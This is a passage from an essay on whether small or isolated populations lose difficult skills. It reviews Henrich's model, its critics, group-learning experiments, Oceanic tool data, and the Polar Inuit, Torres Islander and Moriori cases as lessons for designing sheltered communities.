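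So the dispute depends on how people learn in practice, and here Henrich and colleagues have the better case. They argue that the field studies describe two stages, in which children first learn from their parents and later switch if they see someone more successful. Aka foragers, for example, learn from great hunters and prestigious shamans. One study that Vaesen and colleagues themselves cite found that Siberian hunter-gatherers refined what their parents had taught them in different ways for different skills, and that one of these ways was copying successful people. Learners can also combine conformity with a preference for success, as when a young hunter picks out the three best hunters and does what most of them do. Population size can matter as long as learners tend to prefer more skilled people, even if they don't find the single best one.

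### What makes a skill hard?

In *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006), Dwight Read proposed an alternative model that separates physical skill from knowledge and accounts for the time people spend learning. Read thinks that Tasmanian tools were good enough for their tasks, and that people more often lose skills because they change how they get food than because they run short of experts. In his 2006 reply, Henrich wrote that "skill" had always included knowledge, and that treating the two separately doesn't change the result. People could pass on either one badly, and that one would limit the whole.

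Ten years later, Read and Claes Andersson found a deeper ambiguity in the model, which holds *α* (how hard a skill is to learn) fixed while *z* (how well someone practises it) changes. After a hundred generations of decline, a bone point would be crudely made but as hard to learn as the first one. Real tools probably don't behave like that, since a crude point is usually easier to copy. If *α* fell along with *z*, the decline could stop at a simpler tool that the smaller population could maintain. Henrich describes such a stopping point, but Andersson and Read point out that he argues for it only in words and that his equations do not produce it. *Model 9* includes an exercise in which students make *α* depend on the average level of skill.

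Andersson and Read also question whether any of a community's skills are close to the limit of what its population can sustain. If 20,000 people have only skills that 20 people could maintain, a fall to 5,000 would not make them lose any. Andersson and Read think this is true of foragers, because a band of a few dozen has to be self-sufficient and can't rely on techniques that only a handful of people in a wide region have mastered. This would explain how the Tasmanians kept their baskets and canoes. The argument is less reassuring for a modern settlement, where most people cannot do most of the jobs.

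Researchers also can't tell how difficult a skill is by looking at the finished object. Vaesen and colleagues object that other researchers define complexity differently, by counting a tool's parts or the connections between them, and that the effect of population may not appear under those definitions. Henrich and colleagues answer that the equations contain a term for skill but none for complexity, and that counting parts is one way of testing them. This is a reasonable defence of the equations, but the tests still rely on part counts as a rough substitute for difficulty. Andersson and Read give the example of stone beads from Khambhat in India, which are plain spheres with a single part but are extremely difficult to make. Henrich hoped that experimental archaeologists would estimate *α* and *β* for real crafts. Until someone does, the ratios of 7, 8 and 9 are only illustrations.

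Vaesen and colleagues argue that a population that has lost its most gifted members could also compensate by spending more time on training, which in Henrich's terms would lower *α*. Or it might accept the decline. A village that used to catch 100 fish a day with nets and now catches 90 has no obvious reason to switch to hand lines, especially if it has fewer mouths to feed. Both points make it less likely that a drop in skill would lead people to abandon a technique. But training takes time, and people in a small settlement may have little to spare when each has to cover several trades.

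### Numbers for a shelter

Rearranging the formula gives the hardest skill that a community can sustain. With *N* learners, *α*/*β* can be at most ln *N* + 0.577.

| People in the community | Hardest sustainable *α*/*β* if everyone learns the skill | If one person in 1,000 learns it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 23.4 | 16.5 |
| 10 million | 16.7 | 9.8 |
| 10,000 | 9.8 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 5.2 | Probably nobody learns it |

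The limit falls slowly, by only 2.3 points when a community shrinks to a tenth of its size. A community of 10 million people who all learned the same things would still sustain much harder skills than the Tasmanians could. The second column of figures is more relevant to a modern society, because specialists learn mostly from other specialists. If only one person in 10,000 practises a trade, a country of 10 million has 1,000 practitioners, and its limit for that trade is about 7.5, close to the 7.3 for the 800 Tasmanian learners.

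The kind of shelter determines who counts towards *N*. In a sealed shelter, only the residents count. In a supplied shelter, *N* can collapse without anyone leaving, because few people will train for years to make something that arrives free. A selectively connected community can increase *N* by admitting outside teachers or studying outside work. Henrich and colleagues mention that the Khanty of Siberia borrowed features from Russian horse-drawn sledges after their traditional sledges held up poorly behind snowmobiles. A sealed community would have had to find a solution alone.

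The figures for very large populations depend on the long tail of the Gumbel curve. Under that curve, the best of 8 billion people is about 18 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the average, and the best of 100 is 3.6 above. Under the more familiar normal curve, the leads are about 6.4 and 2.5, so moving from a world of billions to a small settlement would cause a much smaller loss. Vaesen found that Henrich's result still holds with a normal curve, but that a given loss then requires a bigger fall in population. Henrich and colleagues defend the Gumbel curve, arguing that repeatedly picking the best of a group tends to produce it. Andersson and Read accept this for the masters but see no reason why the learners' results should follow the same curve. The exact value of 23.4 is therefore not very reliable.

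The model also leaves out records. Its learners can copy only the previous generation, so any loss of skill carries over to the next generation. If a book or film preserved everything that mattered about how the best hook-maker in history worked, each generation could copy that hook-maker, and average skill would stay a fixed distance below that standard instead of sinking. Good teachers and textbooks would narrow the distance by lowering *α*. In another comment on Andersson and Read's paper, Michael O'Brien and Alexander Bentley ask whether an unbroken chain of masters and apprentices kept the traditions of Palaeolithic cave art alive, or whether people many generations apart imitated the paintings on the walls. If they imitated the paintings, the tradition could have survived periods with no living expert.

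### Networks inside the shelter

Learners in Henrich's model can observe everyone in the community, but real people mostly know a few dozen others. *Revisiting the Effect of Population Size on Cumulative Cultural Evolution* (2015) presents a mathematical model in which people learn within small networks. In that model, total population has little effect on the level at which average skill settles. The size of each person's network and the rate of copying errors usually matter more. A larger population produces innovations sooner, but this makes much difference only when innovations are very rare.

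The two sides cite the same 2012 model by Kobayashi and Aoki for opposite purposes. Henrich and colleagues report that, in large populations, population size has an even stronger effect in this model than in Henrich's original, and that the number of people each learner can observe also matters. Andersson and Read report that the model requires far smaller populations than Henrich's, which Kobayashi and Aoki attribute to overlapping generations, and that population size matters less when learners can reach only people they know. These findings are compatible. They suggest that 10 million sheltered people in isolated villages could be worse at keeping a difficult craft than a much smaller population in which every apprentice can visit every workshop. Andersson and Read add that hard skills take long and close contact to learn, so a brief visit would not be enough.

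Larger groups can also have more tools because they have more inventors and lose fewer tools by accident, as in Ben-Oren and colleagues' model. Henrich's equation leaves out both effects, so evidence that larger groups have more tools is not enough to confirm his explanation.

Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, examine one of these other effects, the chance loss of variants. They borrow a stricter definition of effective population size from genetics. It is the size of an idealised population, in which everyone is equally likely to be copied, that would lose variants by chance at the same rate as the real one. Henrich's population has an effective size of one under this definition, however many learners it contains, because they all copy the same person. The measure indicates how much variety a community keeps, not how skilled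 its people are.

A community's history can leave it with less cultural variety than its headcount suggests. In an example from Deffner and colleagues, one population has held steady at 500. Another has 1,000 people but had only ten of them ten generations ago, which gives it an effective size of about 92. If one person in ten invents a new variant of a trait and the rest copy at random, the steady population should have about 223 variants and the larger one about 41. Deffner and colleagues note that culture may recover from such a bottleneck much faster than genes do. Having everyone learn from a few sources also lowers the effective size. A settlement that raised all its children on the same excellent textbooks might preserve its techniques well, but it would have fewer alternatives to try when one stopped working.

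## Testing the population explanation: experiments and toolkits

If Henrich's model is right, small groups should be worse than large ones at keeping and improving difficult skills. Researchers have looked for this effect in volunteers doing short laboratory tasks and in the tools of real societies. Most of the laboratory results fit this prediction. The tools of islanders and farmers also fit it, but those of hunter-gatherers mostly don't.

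### Arrowheads, nets and knots

In an experiment published in 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues divided 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes the procedure. Each student watched a short video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then played 15 rounds of a computer game, drawing one of the two tools each time. The game scored each drawing by how much food the tool would catch, and players could see their teammates' designs and scores before trying again. Most first attempts were worse than the tools in the video. By the end, players in groups of 8 and 16 were making tools as good as those in the video or better, while smaller groups did less well. Groups of 16 did about as well as groups of 8, so the benefit of extra people may level off quickly, at least for this task.

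The net was harder to make than the arrowhead, and some groups gave up on it. In the last round, nobody drew a net in eight of the pairs, five of the groups of four, two of the groups of eight and one of the groups of 16. In *Group size and cultural complexity*, Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. A group of 16 has many more chances than a pair to include someone who draws nets, so by their calculation the large groups should have kept the net even more often than they did.

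*Derex et al. reply* (2014) responds that Andersson and Read had treated players as independent when they were copying one another. It estimates that a player alone would end up drawing arrowheads 80 percent of the time. At that rate, the chance that nobody draws a net is 64 percent in a pair (0.8²) but less than 3 percent in a group of 16 (0.8¹⁶), and the actual counts were close to these predictions. Individual players in larger groups chose the net somewhat more often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

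The reply is convincing, but it narrows the result. For the net, which is difficult to make, the experiment mainly shows that a big group is more likely to include someone who still makes it. That would still matter in a sheltered population, because one remaining expert can teach others.

Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues (2014), in *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, varied how many people each learner could copy. Each generation of volunteers learned from the one before and then taught the next. In the first experiment, beginners used image-editing software. Skill improved over ten generations when each learner had five teachers, but not when each had one. The second experiment started with people the researchers had trained to tie difficult knots. Skill declined in later generations, and faster with one teacher per learner than with five. Having few teachers left the image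 editors behind others who were improving, which is a relative loss, and sped up an absolute loss among the knot-tiers.

The knot experiment also supports Henrich's assumption about whom people copy. Learners knew how each of five demonstrators had scored and could watch as many as they liked, but nearly all watched just one.

### Paper planes

Caldwell and Millen (2010) got a different result with paper planes. They let people study planes by one, two or three predecessors before folding their own, and the number of predecessors made no difference to how far the new planes flew. But everyone had the same total time, so people with three planes to study had less time for each. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), Fay, De Kleine and colleagues removed this difference in a larger experiment with 543 Australian students. Each student looked at the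 planes of one, two or four people from the previous generation, with equal time per plane, and each chain ran for eight generations.

The smallest groups improved most. When students had one predecessor to copy, planes in the eighth generation flew 1.21 metres further than those in the first. With two predecessors, the gain was only 0.22 metres, and with four, the planes flew 0.23 metres less far, though neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The larger groups had even begun with better planes to copy. Students in every condition copied good planes more closely than bad ones, but the more planes they saw, the less accurately they copied overall. Fay and colleagues suggest the students had too much to remember.

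Derex and Mesoudi object that this does not test Henrich's model, because the students had to look at every plane, in random order, while Henrich's learners pick the best person and ignore the rest. This is a fair defence of the model, but it also means that extra teachers help only when learners can tell who is good and give that person their full attention. Learners often can't tell who is good in work where results take years to appear, such as forestry or designing a constitution.

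The task has another weakness. Some students worked alone, folding eight planes each, and improved by 1.38 metres, about as much as the best chains. If one person can achieve in eight attempts what a chain achieves in eight generations, the task doesn't involve much cumulative culture.

### What a short experiment can show about centuries

According to Derex and Mesoudi's review, five experiments from four research groups had found by 2020 that larger groups do better, and two had not. Both reviewers had run experiments of this kind. The positive results come from different tasks, so a quirk of one task is unlikely to explain them all.

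These experiments support Henrich's prediction better than his explanation of it. In most of them, learners could combine ideas from several people, which Henrich's equation leaves out. Some of the tasks also made it almost impossible to lose a skill. A large group could score well because its members combined ideas and invented more, but that would be little evidence about whether a small group forgets.

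The experiments also can't show how many people a real craft needs, which is the number a shelter's planners would most want. Laboratory generations and training last only minutes, so a result from 16 students can't show whether 800 toolmakers are enough to sustain a craft that takes ten years to master. The volunteers also lack remedies that a real community would try over decades, such as longer apprenticeships, which may make losses look more likely than they are. But the skills tested are far easier than most trades, which may have the opposite effect.

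### Partly connected groups

The experiments so far compare larger groups with smaller ones. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, kept group size fixed and changed who could see whose work. They put 144 students in groups of six and asked each group to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. In each of 72 trials, a player had 25 seconds to combine three ingredients and then saw how well the mixture worked. Two particular mixtures each produced a new ingredient that opened a separate line of discoveries, A or B. Players could make good progress along either line, but after three steps they needed to combine the third ingredient from line A with the third from line B.

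In 12 of the 24 groups, every player could see everyone else's results after each trial. Each of the other 12 groups began as three separate pairs. After 36 trials, one player at a time moved to another pair for three trials and then returned to their original pair for three, until every player had made one visit.

| Result by the end | Fully connected groups (12) | Partly connected groups (12) |
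|---|---|---|
| Reached the third step of line A | 6 | 11 |
| Reached the third step of line B | 4 | 8 |
| Reached both | 0 | 7 |

The fully connected groups did better at first. As soon as one member made a discovery, the others usually adopted it, so the whole group followed the same line. By then the other line looked like a step backwards, so nobody explored it. These groups found their best remedy after 35 trials on average and didn't improve on it in the second half of the game. The isolated pairs were slower, but they often followed different lines. When visitors arrived from a pair that had taken the other line, they and their hosts could combine their discoveries. All seven groups that reached the third step on both lines went on to combine them.

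Isolation did not always help. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to choose the same line. In the other two, pairs that had started on different lines switched to the more successful one after a visit, and the group lost its diversity.

Derex and Boyd point out that the result depends on the problem. An earlier study by Mason and Watts found that well-connected groups did better when searching a map for the best location. Players could jump to any point on the map at any time, so getting stuck mattered less. Derex and Boyd argue that technology is more like their remedies, because each invention depends on earlier ones.

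Derex and Boyd also made it very easy to keep a discovery. Players could click on a new ingredient to see how to make it, whereas real pairs of people cut off from everyone else would forget things. The experiment is therefore good evidence that separation can help a population invent, but not that it is safe for skills that are hard to pass on. Derex and Boyd expect the best arrangement outside the laboratory to have enough contact to prevent losses and enough separation for groups to try different things.

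### Ten societies in Oceania

Islands are a natural place to look for an effect of population size because the sea limits how many people can learn from one another. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared the tools that ten Pacific societies used to get food from the sea around the time of early European contact. The data are in *Oceanic tool complexity*, a statistics teaching page from StatisticalRethinkingJulia. In the data, "contact" means how much each society interacted with other societies.

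| Society | Population | Contact | Kinds of tool | Average parts per tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | Low | 13 | 3.2 |
| Tikopia | 1,500 | Low | 22 | 4.7 |
| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | Low | 24 | 4.0 |
| Yap | 4,791 | High | 43 | 5.0 |
| Lau Fiji | 7,400 | High | 33 | 5.0 |
| Trobriand | 8,000 | High | 19 | 4.0 |
| Chuuk | 9,200 | High | 40 | 3.8 |
| Manus | 13,000 | Low | 28 | 6.6 |
| Tonga | 17,500 | High | 55 | 5.4 |
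| Hawaii | 275,000 | Low | 71 | 6.6 |

Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula and about five and a half times as many kinds of tool, with twice as many parts in each. In the statistical model that StatisticalRethinkingJulia fits to the data, a society with ten times the population has about 1.8 times as many kinds of tool. If the same were true of one community over time, it would lose a little under half of its toolkit if its population fell to a tenth. That is a large assumption, because the data cover different societies at one moment and don't track any of them as they shrank.

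The sample has only ten societies, and Hawaii has a far larger population than the others. *God Spiked the Integers*, a chapter of an online statistics course, shows that Hawaii influences the fitted curve more than any other society does. Without Hawaii, the correlation between the logarithms of population and number of tools is still 0.72, down from 0.81. But among the societies ranging in population from Yap to Manus, which is nearly three times as large, the number of tools follows no obvious trend.

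Contact may explain some of this scatter. Yap and Chuuk, which were well connected, had many more tools than Santa Cruz and Manus, the isolated islands closest to them in population. The Trobriand Islands are an exception, with plenty of contact but fewer tools than tiny Tikopia. Five well-connected and five isolated societies are too few to show how much contact matters.

The same correlation could also have arisen if better fishing gear fed more people and so allowed the populations to grow.

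### Farmers and hunter-gatherers

Vaesen and colleagues argue that a fair test has to compare population with at least one other possible cause. In 2016 they found eight studies that did this, and only two supported a population effect. One was Kline and Boyd's, and the other covered 45 small-scale farming and herding societies on several continents. Of the other six, four found that complexity was related only to environmental risk, and a fifth found that it was related to both risk and how often people moved. The sixth attributed the change it studied to altered ecological and demographic conditions.

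Environmental risk here means the danger that the food supply will fail. A hunter whose family will starve if a seal escapes has good reason to spend days making a complicated harpoon, while someone who can collect shellfish all year does not. On this view, people make the tools they need, whatever the size of their population, so a supplied shelter of any size could lose skills because its people had little need for them.

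The count of six to two overstates the case against Henrich. Derex and Mesoudi mention a complaint that several of the negative studies reuse the same data and so should not count as separate tests. Risk is also not always the better predictor. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), Collard, Ruttle and colleagues examined 40 societies and found that population accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of food-getting tools and 39 percent of the variation in their total number of parts. When they added risk to the analysis, population was the only significant factor.

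The studies disagree mostly because they cover different kinds of society. Population size predicts the toolkits of farmers and herders fairly well but those of hunter-gatherers badly. People in a shelter would presumably farm, so the studies that found a link between population and toolkits are probably the better guide.

But those studies may be measuring the effect of specialisation rather than population size, as Henrich thinks. Vaesen and colleagues point out that larger societies usually have more specialists, who can master harder techniques even when few other people know the craft. Neither of the two positive studies in their count controlled for this. If specialisation is the real cause, a small settlement has too few customers to support a full-time blacksmith, but it might keep the craft by paying one anyway. On Henrich's account, paying one blacksmith would not be enough, because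 the craft also needs many learners.

### Counting the right people

Henrich and colleagues reply that the negative studies measured the wrong population. Their theory concerns the number of people who share information, which may have little to do with the census figure for a tribe or language group. Suppose a band of 300 people regularly meets and marries among 5,000 neighbours. Its members can learn from 5,300 people, so a researcher who records the population as 300 will wrongly conclude that small populations can sustain complex tools. Kline and Boyd make the same criticism of earlier tests, which used continental societies whose contact rates were unknown, and they chose to study islands for that reason.

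The criticism is sound, but it also applies to the farming societies, which lived on continents and had neighbours too. If supporters accept census counts when the result is positive and reject them when it is negative, no result could count against the theory. Their partial defence is that bad measurement usually hides a real relationship and seldom creates a false one, so a positive result from crude census figures is somewhat more informative than a negative one. This defence fails if the error has a pattern, for example if populous societies also had more outside contact.

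*Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* suggests that the problem is even harder. In this computer simulation, even rare contact with other groups, especially large ones, could greatly enlarge a population's toolkit, and two populations of the same size could have very different numbers of tools. Researchers would therefore need to know about occasional visitors as well as regular neighbours, and that information is lost for most past societies.

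Henrich's equation describes how skilled an individual is, as Derex and Mesoudi note, but archaeologists usually have only the tools of a whole community. A village could have many kinds of tools because its people are very skilled or because different families make different things.

The theory can still be tested, though most existing data cannot test it well. Researchers could estimate contact from trade goods or marriages, then predict which groups should have the simplest tools before looking at the toolkits. Kline and Boyd's division into high and low contact is a rough version of this. Small groups that were truly isolated would be the best test, because their census population would match the number of people they could learn from. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (Read 2012) describes two Inuit groups in Greenland that made complex implements with only a few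 hundred people each to learn from. If they were as isolated as Read believes, supporters of the theory cannot explain these implements by contact with neighbours.

### Size, contact and structure

Newer studies focus less on whether population matters and more on how people are connected. *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture* describes a simulation in which a fully connected population accumulated more culture as it grew, but with diminishing returns, since each tenfold increase in population added about the same amount. When the researchers varied how many people each individual could learn from, more links always pushed the most advanced skills further. But people also tried fewer things, and the average benefit across the group was highest at a moderate number of links. This agrees with Derex and Boyd's experiment, though both studies used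 simplified worlds whose rules the researchers wrote.

Real hunter-gatherers may have a similar structure. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture in animals, humans and machines* reviews a study in which the BaYaka of Central Africa used 32 medicinal plants, but no single person knew all of them. Small camps know different things, and visitors carry some of that knowledge between them. If so, the size of one camp is a poor guide to the knowledge its people can draw on, and losing touch with other camps could reduce that knowledge more than losing a few members would.

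Together, the tests make it likely that a very small sheltered community would struggle to keep its harder skills, and that outside contact would help. They give no reason to think that a community of millions would lose its skills merely because it was smaller than the world it had left. Nobody knows where between those sizes the danger begins, and how people organise their learning may matter as much as their number.

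Splitting humanity among many sealed galaxies, as kh's proposal would allow, looks like a poor arrangement. Settlements might develop in usefully different directions, as the pairs did in Derex and Boyd's experiment. But the partly connected groups in that experiment were behind the fully connected ones until people started to move between pairs, and only then overtook them. Galaxies that can never exchange visitors would have the early disadvantage without the later gain. A single large settlement could get some of the same benefit from towns or schools that work separately and regularly exchange people.

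## Polar Inuit, Torres Islanders and Moriori: three smaller cases

Tasmania's bone tools disappeared thousands of years before anyone could write about it, so the reasons are debatable. Three smaller cases are better documented, at least in how they ended. The Polar Inuit of Greenland lost their kayaks, bows and fish spears, and the Torres Islanders of Melanesia lost their canoes. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands in the Pacific gave up their ancestors' crops but kept a ban on killing for centuries.

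Henrich's model attributes the loss of skills to copying errors that build up over generations. A skill can also disappear because the few people who have it die, or because it doesn't work where people now live. These three causes threaten different skills and need different remedies.

| Cause | Skills at risk | Speed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of specialists | Those that few people know, easy or hard | One epidemic can be enough | Spare experts, and surviving examples of their work |
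| Copying error | The hardest to copy | Usually many generations | More learners, or contact with other groups |
| New environment | Those that don't work there | Until people stop trying | New skills that suit the place |

The remedies differ in how many more people they require. If an epidemic kills each expert with probability *d*, and the deaths are independent, it kills all *k* experts with probability $d^k$. An epidemic that kills 60 percent of older people has a 22 percent chance of killing all of a community's three kayak builders. With ten builders, the chance falls to 0.6 percent. Real deaths cluster in families and camps, so the true risk is higher. Still, seven more builders remove most of the danger, while seven more learners would make almost no difference to a skill that needs 1,670 by Henrich's formula.

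### The Polar Inuit

The Polar Inuit, or Inughuit, live in far north-west Greenland. *Development of Polar Inughuit Culture in the Smith Sound Region* (LeMoine and Darwent, 2016) calls them the most northerly indigenous people in the world. Their ancestors arrived from the west in the thirteenth century with dog sledges, kayaks, large skin boats and whaling harpoons. *Introducing the North Water* (Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow, 2018) reports that they lost touch with everyone else between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries. When the British naval officer John Ross reached them in 1818, they believed they were alone in the universe.

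The American explorer Elisha Kane counted 140 Polar Inuit in the 1850s, and Isaac Hayes, who had travelled with Kane, counted only about a hundred in the early 1860s. By the method Henrich used for Tasmania, 140 people would include about 28 learners of any one craft. The hardest skill they could sustain would have an *α*/*β* of about 3.9, compared with 7.3 for the Tasmanians.

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, call the Polar Inuit the best-documented case of a small, isolated population losing useful technology. Kane and Hayes found that the Polar Inuit had no kayaks, no bows and arrows and no leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). Their snow houses lacked the long entrance tunnels that keep heat in. They couldn't hunt caribou, could hunt seals for only part of the year, and caught few of the Arctic char that filled the local streams. Boyd and colleagues blame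 an epidemic in the 1820s that killed the older, more knowledgeable people. Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions, so they had no old kayaks to copy. In about 1862, migrants from Baffin Island in Canada brought the missing tools back.

The epidemic in this account comes too late to explain the loss. According to Hastrup and colleagues, the kayaks, bows and leisters had already gone when Europeans first arrived in 1818. Ross met only the hunters who visited his ship near Cape York, so a few kayaks could have lasted longer further north, but the archaeological evidence also suggests an earlier loss. Hastrup, Andersen and colleagues (2018), in *Life around the North Water ecosystem*, conclude that hunting from boats had ended "well before the 19th century".

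Walls, Knudsen and Larsen (2015), in *Inughuit Open Water Hunting Before the Nineteenth Century*, put the end of kayaking somewhat later. They radiocarbon-dated caribou antler from a kayak that an explorer had found north of the Inughuit settlements in 1921, and the dates were surprisingly recent. They argue that local people kept kayaking until shortly before the colonial period. *The Morris Bay Kayak* (2016), by the same three researchers, reconstructs the boat's frame but still describes the role of kayak hunting in Inughuit history as poorly understood.

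An epidemic may still have caused the loss if it struck earlier. LeMoine, Kaplan and Darwent (2016), in *Living on the Edge*, write that the Inughuit had lost the tools "some generations back", probably when a massive epidemic suddenly reduced the population. But no visitor could have recorded an epidemic before 1818, so this cause is inferred. The earlier date also makes the failure to recover the tools more striking. Hardly anyone alive in 1860 could have seen a kayak in use if the tools had disappeared before 1818, whereas middle-aged people would have seen kayaks as children if the loss had happened in the 1820s.

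#### Did they want the tools, and could they not remake them?

Boyd and colleagues argue that the Polar Inuit would have benefited from the tools throughout this period and remembered them, but couldn't work out how to make them. There is good evidence that they would have benefited. The sea there is frozen for ten months of the year, according to the Encyclopedia Arctica, so a kayak is useful only briefly. But in that short season, later Inughuit used kayaks to hunt walrus, narwhal, white whales and seals. One of the Baffin migrants told the Danish explorer Knud Rasmussen in 1903 that before the kayaks came, people had to catch enough animals from the spring ice to last them through the summer.

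Bows would have been useful too. Hastrup and colleagues describe a hypothesis by the zoologist Christian Vibe that the cold, dry and stable weather from about 1810 to 1860 favoured caribou in this region. If Vibe was right, caribou were doing well while the Inughuit had no good way to shoot them. The Inughuit also took up the tools as soon as the migrants arrived, which would be odd if they had abandoned those tools as useless. The population later grew, though trade with Europeans may have contributed.

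The evidence that the Inughuit could not remake the tools is weaker. Boyd and colleagues cite no failed attempt, and infer the inability from decades in which nobody succeeded. They also say that the Inughuit remembered all three tools, but Rasmussen's migrant said of the salmon spear that "they did not know the implement". He was one of the teachers and was speaking some forty years later, so he probably exaggerated somewhat. But he also admitted that the migrants had adopted the local sledge because it was better than theirs.

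Another possible reason is a shortage of wood. *Life around the North Water ecosystem* groups the end of kayak-building with other crafts that needed wood, and only a little Siberian driftwood reaches this coast. Even someone who knew how to build a kayak could not have built one without material for the frame. But a tunnel into a snow house needs only snow, and the migrants had to teach the Inughuit how to build that tunnel. This is the best evidence that the Inughuit lacked knowledge as well as wood.

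The shape of the new kayaks is further evidence. Boyd and colleagues report that Polar Inuit kayaks around 1900 closely resembled the large, broad boats of Baffin Island, not the small, slim ones of West Greenland. The builders had evidently copied what their teachers showed them, and any surviving memory of the older boats had little influence on the design. Over the next half-century the kayaks became more like those of West Greenland.

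The losses don't fit Henrich's model neatly. The Inughuit had far fewer people than Tasmania, yet they kept their harpoons, warm clothing and excellent dog sledges, which are hard to make. They may have kept the sledges because they depended on them for most of the year, so there was always somebody to learn from. Fewer people would have built kayaks if wood was scarce, and a few deaths could then have ended kayak building. Whaling had already stopped in the fifteenth century, possibly because bowhead whales changed their routes as the climate cooled, and the largest harpoons went out of use.

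#### How the tools came back

The recovery began with Qillarsuaq (also spelled Qitdlarssuaq), a shaman who seems to have left southern Baffin Island after a killing in the early 1840s (Jeppesen, Appelt and colleagues 2018, *Living in an oasis*). He killed again further north, fled, and reached the Inughuit in the early 1860s. The group that arrived numbered only about 16. They stayed for some six years before Qillarsuaq decided to go home. Most of them left with him, but the kayaks and bows remained in use.

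Earlier visitors had not restored the missing tools. Ross had brought an interpreter from West Greenland, where people used kayaks, and whalers and explorers visited in the following decades. Most of those visits were short, as LeMoine and colleagues point out, though Kane and Hayes stayed for whole winters. The Baffin migrants, by contrast, lived by the skills they taught and joined local families. A century later, 38 percent of the population could trace some of their ancestry to the migrants.

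A selectively connected shelter could deliberately arrange this kind of rescue by inviting a few experts to live with its people for several years. Residents of a sealed shelter would have to recover such skills unaided, and the Inughuit case gives little reason to hope that they would do so within a few generations.

### The Torres Islands

W. H. R. Rivers, an English anthropologist and psychiatrist who did fieldwork in Melanesia in 1908, made the classic argument that a craft can die with its specialists. In "The Disappearance of Useful Arts" (1912), he asked how people who lived beside the sea could lose something as useful as a canoe. One of his main examples was the Torres Islands, a short chain at the northern end of what is now Vanuatu. The islanders had once built canoes, but by then they travelled between islands on bamboo rafts.

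The Torres Islands had a small population, and new diseases and recruitment for overseas plantations had been shrinking populations across this part of Melanesia. The islanders were only partly isolated, since mission ships called and people in the Banks Islands, the next group to the south, still had canoes. So the Torres Islanders could hardly have forgotten that canoes existed.

Rivers argued that in much of the Pacific only a few men built canoes, and that their work included ritual as well as carpentry. People thought the rites were as necessary as the cutting and lashing. If the men who knew the rites died without successors, others who had watched them work all their lives might still be able to shape a hull. But they would not regard it as a proper canoe or trust themselves to it, so the craft would end even if the practical knowledge survived for a while.

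Henrich's equation does not cover this situation, in which people who could have made a decent copy don't try because they lack the right to. Modern professions have rules with a similar effect. If a settlement allowed only licensed surgeons to operate and to grant licences, then after the last one died no one could operate or license a new surgeon, even if the nurses knew the procedures well.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Rivers reconstructed the deaths of craftsmen after the event, relying partly on how people organised the work elsewhere in the Pacific. The conclusion also helped him defend a theory. He had come to believe that successive migrations had shaped the cultures of Oceania, and an obvious objection was that some supposed descendants of seafarers had no seagoing boats. That objection is much weaker if useful arts can disappear. Boyd and colleagues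 say only that some Pacific island groups "apparently" lost canoes, pottery, and the bow and arrow.

The Torres Islanders had not resumed building canoes when Rivers wrote, although they had neighbours who could have shown them how. If Rivers was right about the rites, learning the carpentry would not have been enough. Customs may have made the deaths of experts more damaging among both the Torres Islanders and the Polar Inuit. The Polar Inuit buried tools with their owners, and the Torres Islanders would not accept a canoe from an unqualified builder.

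The more specialists a society needs, the more often it runs this risk. Ben-Oren and colleagues apply their model of specialised trades to the Norse farmers who settled Greenland in 986 and disappeared in the late fifteenth century. At its height the settlement had several thousand people. The model suggests that this might have been too few to sustain a specialised society once its links with other Norse populations weakened. The Inuit, with less division of labour, may have been better able to survive in small groups. Historians have many other explanations for the end of Norse Greenland, so this case can't confirm the model. The Polar Inuit do show that around a hundred people can survive losing important tools.

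### The Moriori

The Moriori are the indigenous people of the Chatham Islands, 767 km south-east of mainland New Zealand. According to Davis and Solomon in New Zealand's official online encyclopedia, scholars once thought the Moriori were Melanesian but now trace them to the same Polynesian ancestors as the Māori. They had lived apart from other people for roughly three centuries when a British ship called in 1791. In 1835 they probably numbered between 1,500 and 1,800, judging by the encyclopedia's figures for deaths that year.

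Polynesian settlers normally took crops such as taro and kūmara (sweet potato) with them, but the Chathams were too cold for these plants. The Moriori lived instead on fish, shellfish, seals, seabirds and the kernels of the kopi tree. The islands also had no trees large enough for a big canoe's hull. In 2024 people found the remains of an oceangoing canoe on the north coast, dated to about 1440 to 1470. Later Moriori built rafts from flax stalks and other light plants, with kelp for buoyancy. Waves washed through these rafts instead of swamping them, and crews used them to reach offshore rocks where seabirds nested.

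Growing kūmara was an absolute loss for the Moriori, but a bigger population or better teachers would not have prevented it, because the crop needed warm soil. Skills that suited the place survived. Henrich names the Moriori among the cool-climate peoples who, unlike the Tasmanians, depended on fishing. There were fewer Moriori than Tasmanians, but they had been isolated for a far shorter time, so they are weak evidence against the population theory.

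The loss of long-distance sailing has more than one possible cause. Nobody could build the boats without large timber, or practise navigation without the boats. Getting timber two hundred years later would therefore not have restored the voyages. The old crops never became practical, though Europeans later brought potatoes, which grow well in the cool climate. Settlers on kh's Earth-like planet would avoid most losses of this kind if its soil and weather were also like Earth's.

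#### Nunuku's Law

The Moriori also kept a ban on killing, an institution that many larger societies have failed to build. According to Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, an ancestor named Nunuku-whenua permanently banned killing and the eating of human flesh after bloody fighting between early inhabitants and later arrivals. By tradition, Nunuku's Law still allowed two men with a quarrel to fight with light staves, but they had to stop when one of them drew blood.

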